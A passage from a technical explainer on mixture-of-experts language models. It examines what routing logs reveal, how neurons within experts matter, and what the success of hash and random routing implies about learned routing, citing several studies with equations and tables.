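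The two routers had nearly equal perplexity, and which one did better depended on the training schedule. Specialisation was no better with anchors. A separate language model scored how similar in meaning each expert's 20 top tokens were, averaging 0.362 for the cosine router and 0.361 for the linear one. Three language models rated the word lists of 2,041 experts on a ten-point scale. They gave the cosine router's experts 0.12 to 0.18 points more, which wasn't statistically significant. All three classified roughly half of the experts with both routers as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation or suffixes.

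In the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews", for example, the word "film" goes mainly to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie". "Reviews" goes mainly to an expert whose top tokens are a hyphen, "und" and a percent sign. Both choices can be traced equally well because each token is close to its expert's anchor, but only the first makes sense to a person.

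Even the gain in traceability is modest. If $w_i$ is the row for expert $i$ in a linear router's matrix, its score is

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos(h, w_i).$$

A linear router also ranks experts by angle, since the length of $h$ is the same for every expert, but experts with longer rows have an advantage. Anyone with the parameters can calculate both the angle and the row length. Anchors remove the differences in length, which makes scores easier to compare between experts.

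A router designed to be readable can therefore make it clear why an expert's score was high without making the expert's function any clearer. In these experiments, specialisation depended more on the training recipe than on the type of router. A readable router also doesn't show what an expert computes. The two-vector experts made their computation easier to understand, but Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their results extend to experts of ordinary size or to models with billions of parameters.

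### Different allocations with the same output

*Router Drift Control* constructs a case in which the allocation makes no difference to the output. Suppose two allocations for a token have all but one expert in common. Call the common experts $S$, and let the remaining expert be $a$ in one allocation and $b$ in the other, with the same weight $g$. The layer's outputs are

$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x) + g\,E_a(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x) + g\,E_b(x).$$

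If $E_a(x) = E_b(x)$ for this token and the rest of the computation is the same, the model gives each possible next token the same probability whichever expert it uses. The two logs differ, but that difference doesn't explain anything about the answer.

Different experts in a trained model would rarely produce exactly equal outputs. But the text can stay the same without an exact match, and some of Zhu's runs did produce the same tokens despite different routing. Readers comparing two logs should therefore check whether the predictions changed before interpreting a change in experts.

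### Neurons inside an expert

A log can also stay the same while the computation changes. An expert contains hundreds of neurons or more, and different inputs activate different ones. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured which neurons contribute most to each kind of text in six models. Let $p(t)$ be the expert's routing weight for token $t$, $a_i(t)$ the activation of its neuron $i$, and $w_i$ the vector along which that neuron writes. The neuron's importance for a collection of texts is

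$$I_i = \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}\;\lVert w_i \rVert.$$

Researchers selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two separate samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

Routing could explain some of this overlap, because two samples of medical text use many of the same experts. But the overlap within a kind of text was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random. So even if two texts used the same experts equally often, the output could depend on different neurons for each text, and a routing log wouldn't show this.

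The top neurons depend on more than subject. Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and ordinary text shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons on average. The formula also measures the size of a contribution, which the removal experiments showed is a poor guide to its effect. However, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues removed a domain's top neurons and report that models rely on them.

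They found a similar gap between routing and computation during training. In 209 of 240 selected comparisons between successive OLMoE checkpoints, at most 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts while the ranking of neurons changed noticeably, including on text not used to select the comparisons. Router saturation, which measures how far routing has settled, would miss these changes.

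### What bypasses the router

In a model with shared experts, each block adds the outputs of self-attention, the shared experts and the routed experts to the hidden state, but a routing log covers only the routed experts. If every routed expert in a layer returned zero, the residual path, which bypasses the routed experts, would still carry forward what earlier layers had added, along with the outputs of that layer's attention and shared experts. This may partly explain why OLMoE, though it has no shared experts, could lose seven of its eight active experts in an early layer with so little effect.

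Shared experts could also weaken attempts to control a model through its routing. When Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion experiment in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two shared experts, forcing the path didn't make religion words more likely. They suspect that its shared experts and many small routed ones leave no single expert with enough influence over a topic, but the models they compared also differ in other ways. Engmann and colleagues never removed the shared experts, so their results for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite don't show how much those experts contribute. Recording the lengths of the incoming hidden state and the three additions would take only four numbers per token and layer and at least show where the routed experts added almost nothing.

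## What the success of hash routing shows about learned routing

Roller and colleagues found in 2021 that a fixed random table could match or beat a learned router. Their result suggests an argument against trying to read learned routing at all:

1. A fixed table from token to expert performs nearly as well as a learned router.
2. The table has no learned meaning.
3. So learned routing has little meaning, or none that matters.

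Hash routing performs as well as learned routing in some settings but not in others. Even if it did so everywhere, that wouldn't show whether people can read learned routing, because a model's loss doesn't measure readability.

### The gap in larger models

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study comparing hash routing with learned routing. The team trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each. The models used between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters per token, and their routed layers had 2 to 512 experts. The hash rule divided a token's ID number by the number of experts and used the remainder to pick the expert. One of the two learned routers was S-BASE, a version of BASE that adjusts the scores to even out the experts' loads. The other used reinforcement learning, which rewarded choices that led to good predictions.

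S-BASE did best at all model sizes and hash routing came last, but the differences were modest. For a given model size, the loss $L$ falls with the number of experts $E$ roughly as

$$L \propto E^{\,b},$$

where $b$ is a small negative number. Doubling the number of experts multiplies the loss by $2^b$. The fitted values of $b$ give these reductions in loss per doubling:

| Parameters used per token | S-BASE | Reinforcement learning | Hash |
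|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 130 million | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Based on the values of $b$, hash routing had 89 percent of S-BASE's benefit per doubling in the smallest models and 79 percent in the largest. "Nearly as well" is still a fair description, but learned routing's relative advantage grew with model size.

Part of the gap may come from crowding. In training, an expert could take at most about twice an even share of the tokens, and the excess tokens got no expert. With 512 experts, twice an even share is 0.4 percent of the text, far less than the share taken up by a word like "the". A token table has to send every "the" to the same expert, so many of them would get no expert. A learned router can spread them over several experts. This disadvantage of tables is unrelated to whether the experts have themes.

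Clark and colleagues also estimated the model size beyond which adding experts stops helping. Their estimates were 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for reinforcement learning and 83 billion for hash routing. S-BASE and reinforcement learning both learn their routes, so these numbers don't show a consistent advantage for learned routing. The estimates are also far above the size of the largest models in the main study, and an error in the second decimal place of one coefficient would change them by orders of magnitude.

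### One routed layer or many

The number of routed layers explains much of the disagreement with the 2021 results. When Clark and colleagues routed a single layer, hash routing matched or slightly beat S-BASE. As they routed more layers, S-BASE kept improving while hash routing levelled off. Most of the comparisons by Roller and colleagues used one routed layer, where hash routing is most competitive.

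Two further tests help to explain the difference. In a model with 25 million parameters, Clark and colleagues let S-BASE choose experts only at the first routed layer and reused those choices in all the later ones. Its loss was then about the same as that of hash routing. They also gave hash routing a different table in each layer, so that words sharing an expert in one layer could separate in the next. This made no difference. (It did help in the 2021 experiments, and the reason for the conflict isn't clear.)

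Since having more combinations of experts wasn't enough on its own, the advantage of learned routing seems to come from choosing experts again at later layers, using hidden states that contain more context.

### Frozen and random routers

Other studies keep the usual router matrix but never train it. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, trained small GPT-2 models with four experts in every block, two per token. They trained the router in one version, froze it at its random starting values in another, and drew new random values for it at every training step in a third. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, made a similar comparison with eight experts, also two per token. The table shows perplexity in both studies.

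| Router | Four experts, OpenWebText | Eight experts, WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Random, then fixed | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| Random, redrawn each time | 26.9 | 34.6 |
| None (dense model) | 26.2 | 33.6 |

The fixed random router did almost as well as the learned one. The router whose random choices kept being redrawn did worse than the dense model, even though the dense model runs one feed-forward network per token instead of two. Routing has to be consistent to be useful, because when the choices keep changing at random, every expert gets a sample of all kinds of tokens. Nothing makes the experts differ, and each learns from only part of the data.

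Fan and colleagues point out that a model with a fixed random router can still learn its routing, unlike one with hash routing. A hash table uses the token's ID, which training can't change, whereas a frozen router multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a fixed matrix $W_r$, and training can still change $x$. If E3 is good at financial uses of "bank", the earlier layers can learn to produce hidden states that score highly for E3 in those contexts. The fixed random router therefore shouldn't be counted as more evidence that learned routes are meaningless.

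Mohamud and colleagues took this further by removing the router matrix and using eight of the 768 numbers in the hidden state as the scores for the eight experts. Perplexity on WikiText was 27.4 with the last eight numbers and 26.5 with eight picked at random for each layer, close to the learned router's 26.7. They also plotted the hidden states and found that tokens with the same expert formed clearer groups in the numbers used for routing than in others. Some of this grouping is unavoidable, because those numbers determine the expert. The perplexities are more convincing, since the model could only perform this well by learning to put useful scores in those numbers.

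These experiments show that a separate learned router is often unnecessary. They provide little evidence about whether the resulting allocation is meaningful, because it still depends on everything the model has learned.

### What the equifinality experiments tested

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) make the strongest recent claim that routing hardly affects quality. Equifinality means reaching the same result by different paths. They ran 62 experiments, and the main ones used models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 two-vector experts in each of eight layers. Training used 1.64 billion tokens, about 14 passes through WikiText-103.

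Five of the models score experts by the angle between vectors but differ in how tokens move through the layer. For example, one picks 12 experts at once, while another picks four in each of three rounds. Each model had three random starts, and all 15 runs ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72.

To show that these five are equally good, it isn't enough to find no significant difference, because a test with too little data would find none either. Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the opposite assumption. It assumes that two models differ by at least some margin $\delta$, and rejects this only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. They set $\delta$ to 0.03 in loss. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so at a perplexity of 34 this is

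$$34 \times (e^{0.03} - 1) \approx 1.0.$$

All ten pairs passed. The two models described above came closest to failing, with an interval from −0.030 to −0.017 that touched the limit. With a margin of 0.02, only five pairs passed. In six of the ten pairs, the difference was small but statistically detectable. "Equivalent" here means that the models differ by less than about one perplexity point, and whether that is negligible depends on the purpose. A standard linear router beat the best of the five models by 1.17 points, slightly more than the margin.

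The confidence intervals come from resampling 50 batches of test text. They show how much the difference between two trained models depends on the choice of text, but not how much it would change if both were retrained. The three random starts test that separately.

The equivalence result also has little bearing on hash routing, because all five models learn their routes. The fixed routers were a separate experiment:

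| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear, learned | 32.76 |
| Five cosine variants, learned | 33.93–34.72 |
| None (dense model with the same computation) | 34.49 |
| Cosine, random and fixed | 35.03 |
| "Hash" | 36.04 |
| Cosine, learned, one expert per token | 36.14 |

The fixed routers in the last three rows lose 1.1 to 2.2 points. Ternovtsii and Bilak call this graceful degradation, but the loss is larger than the whole gain from routing, since the best cosine model beats the dense one by only 0.56 points.

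The "hash" in this table also differs from the method of Roller and colleagues, because the paper describes it as assigning experts by position rather than by token. In the 2021 experiments, a position table did no better than a dense model, so we would expect a poor result here. That result doesn't show how a token table would have done.

Each of these fixed routers was run only once. The learned models' perplexity had a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across random initializations, so the gaps are probably real. But a frozen router's performance also depends on the random values it was given, and one run can't show how much.

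The models' size also limits what the result shows. When experts add so little to a dense model, the choice of routing rule can't make much difference. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their result extends to billions of parameters, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In a study of sparse attention, a different part of the transformer, the gap between learned and random selection disappeared at 1.7 billion parameters. But hash routing seems to fall further behind learned routing as the number of experts grows.

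### A random table still has content

"The table has no learned meaning" is true in the sense that the words a random table assigns to an expert have no common theme. The expert number still depends on the content of the text.

We can put a number on the content. If $x$ is the token and $E$ its expert, the information that the expert number gives about the token is

$$I(E; x) = H(E) - H(E \mid x),$$

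where $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the expert and $H(E \mid x)$ is what remains once we know the token. A token table leaves no uncertainty, so the second term is zero. With 64 equally busy experts, the expert number then gives $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits about the token, whether the table is random or sorts words by theme. A table based on position gives almost nothing about the token, and redrawing the choices at random gives nothing at all.

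This agrees with the experiments, where token tables clearly beat a dense model, position tables don't, and redrawn routers do worse. The current token's identity is especially useful for routing, since tables based on the previous token helped much less. Hash routing succeeds because it divides the work by the most informative local feature of the text, so it is a poor example of routing without content.

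The success of hash routing shows that tokens don't have to be divided among experts by theme, and doing so may even hurt performance. The hash table that kept similar words together did worse than the random one. Roller and colleagues suggest that learned routers may have the same problem, because they tend to send similar tokens to the same expert. If so, a learned router could do worse than a random table because its choices are meaningful, and we couldn't identify that reason from the two models' losses alone.

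### Experts adapt to their allocation

Experts learn from whatever tokens they receive. If we swap the entries for "bank" and "rates" in a hash table before training, the two experts involved will learn different words, but the finished model will probably be just as good. Different allocations can therefore lead to the same loss, which is a good reply to the argument from hash routing.

Let $\ell(A, \theta)$ be the loss of a model with allocation rule $A$ and all its other parameters $\theta$. Comparisons between hash and learned routing measure

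$$L(A) = \min_{\theta}\, \ell(A, \theta),$$

the loss after everything else has adapted to the rule. If $L$ is the same for two rules, either would have served. To find out whether the routes matter in a finished model, we have to keep its parameters $\theta^*$ fixed and change only the allocation, which measures $\ell(A', \theta^*) - \ell(A, \theta^*)$. This difference can be large even when $L(A') = L(A)$.

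*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reports that replacing one router in a trained image model with a random one usually did little harm, but that replacing many severely reduced performance. It concludes that the routes are "far from random or meaningless". The result shows that the experts depend on their particular routes, but not that those routes are meaningful. A hash model trained with a random table would also break if we shuffled the table, because its experts would receive words they had never processed.

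Other experiments confirm that models with similar losses can differ greatly in how readable their routing is. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares models trained on several tasks with and without an extra penalty that ties tasks to experts. Accuracy was about the same. With the penalty, each task went mainly to one expert, while the routing without it was diffuse and had no clear connection with the tasks.

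Fan and colleagues found something similar with Wikipedia articles in English, German, French and Italian. One model used a fixed rule to send each language to its own expert and reached a perplexity of 11.72. Another learned to choose experts once per text and reached a slightly lower 11.61, but its routing didn't separate the languages. In this case the fixed rule was the readable one, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument from hash routing.

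Training the same model twice can also produce different experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the experts from two random starts and found that their parameters were no more similar than chance would give, but the words the experts promoted did overlap. They listed the top 20 words for each expert and matched it with the most similar expert in the other model. The average overlap was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five shared words per pair of lists. This is about five times the chance level, since the best match among 1,024 random lists would score about 0.03. The paper reports 500 times chance because it uses the level for one random pair. The overlap still suggests that both models found some of the same useful groups of words but assigned them to differently numbered experts.

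The experts did contribute to the model's predictions, even though the perplexities were similar. When Ternovtsii and Bilak set all the experts' outputs to zero in the model that uses 12 experts at once, perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The argument from hash routing conflates three claims: that learned routing choices have no meaning, that a model can reach low loss without whatever meaning they have, and that they mostly reflect token identity.

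The evidence shows that learned routing choices have some meaning. RouterInterp's descriptions predicted these choices better than chance, and routing follows language fairly clearly. The descriptions were far from perfect, and most experts seem to cover a mixture of unrelated things. Those two findings come from examining the routing itself, and the performance of hash routing doesn't strengthen or weaken them.

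The claim about low loss has the best support. Extra experts bring most of their benefit even if the words sent to each expert have no common theme, at least in models up to the sizes tested. Soft MoE showed a similar result for images, where fixed mixing weights achieved more than half of the improvement seen with learned ones. But the routing still has to be consistent and related to the content, and token tables fall behind when many layers are routed.

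A near tie between hash and learned routing can also mean that the learned router isn't very good. In trained models, Yoon and colleagues compared the experts chosen for a token with other sets of the same size. The router's preferences predicted well which sets worked best on tokens the models were confident about, but not on the uncertain tokens that determine whether a model solves hard reasoning problems. Better sets consistently existed for those uncertain tokens. The comparison scored each set using the correct next token, which a router doesn't have, so no real router could find all the better sets. Some improvement was possible, though, because retraining one router changed the results on competition problems. Better routers might therefore outperform hash tables by more, and the information they route on might then matter more for the loss.

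The claim that learned routers follow token identity is true of some layers. A good token table should perform as well as a learned router that responds only to the token, but equal performance doesn't prove that the router works this way. The direct evidence is mixed. In gpt-oss-20b, the current token predicted the choice of expert fairly well in layer 4 and much less well in layer 12, and experiments with words such as "bank" show that context can change which experts process the same word. The S-BASE results fit this pattern. When S-BASE chose experts only once, at the first routed layer, it performed about as well as a token table, and the benefit of learning appeared when it could choose again in later layers.

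### What hash routing in early layers adds

DeepSeek-V4 uses hash tables only in its first three MoE layers. Hidden states there contain little context, so using a table instead of a learned router probably loses little. This reasoning doesn't apply to the later layers, which all have learned routers.

Some evidence suggests that learned routers do poorly in early layers. Mohamud and colleagues trained without a balancing penalty and found that the first two layers sent nearly all tokens to about two of the eight experts with each of their content-based routers. They suggest that early hidden states don't yet differ enough to support a finer division. A hash table avoids this because it spreads different words over all the experts from the start. Clark and colleagues also partly blame the first routed layer for the weaker results of models with few routed layers.

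None of this shows that DeepSeek's engineers considered learned routing unnecessary in the early layers or essential in the later ones. A direct test would be to train the same large model twice, once with hash routing in three early layers and once with it in three late layers. If the model with hash routing in the late layers did clearly worse, learned routers in those layers must use information that token identity doesn't supply, and researchers could then try to identify it.
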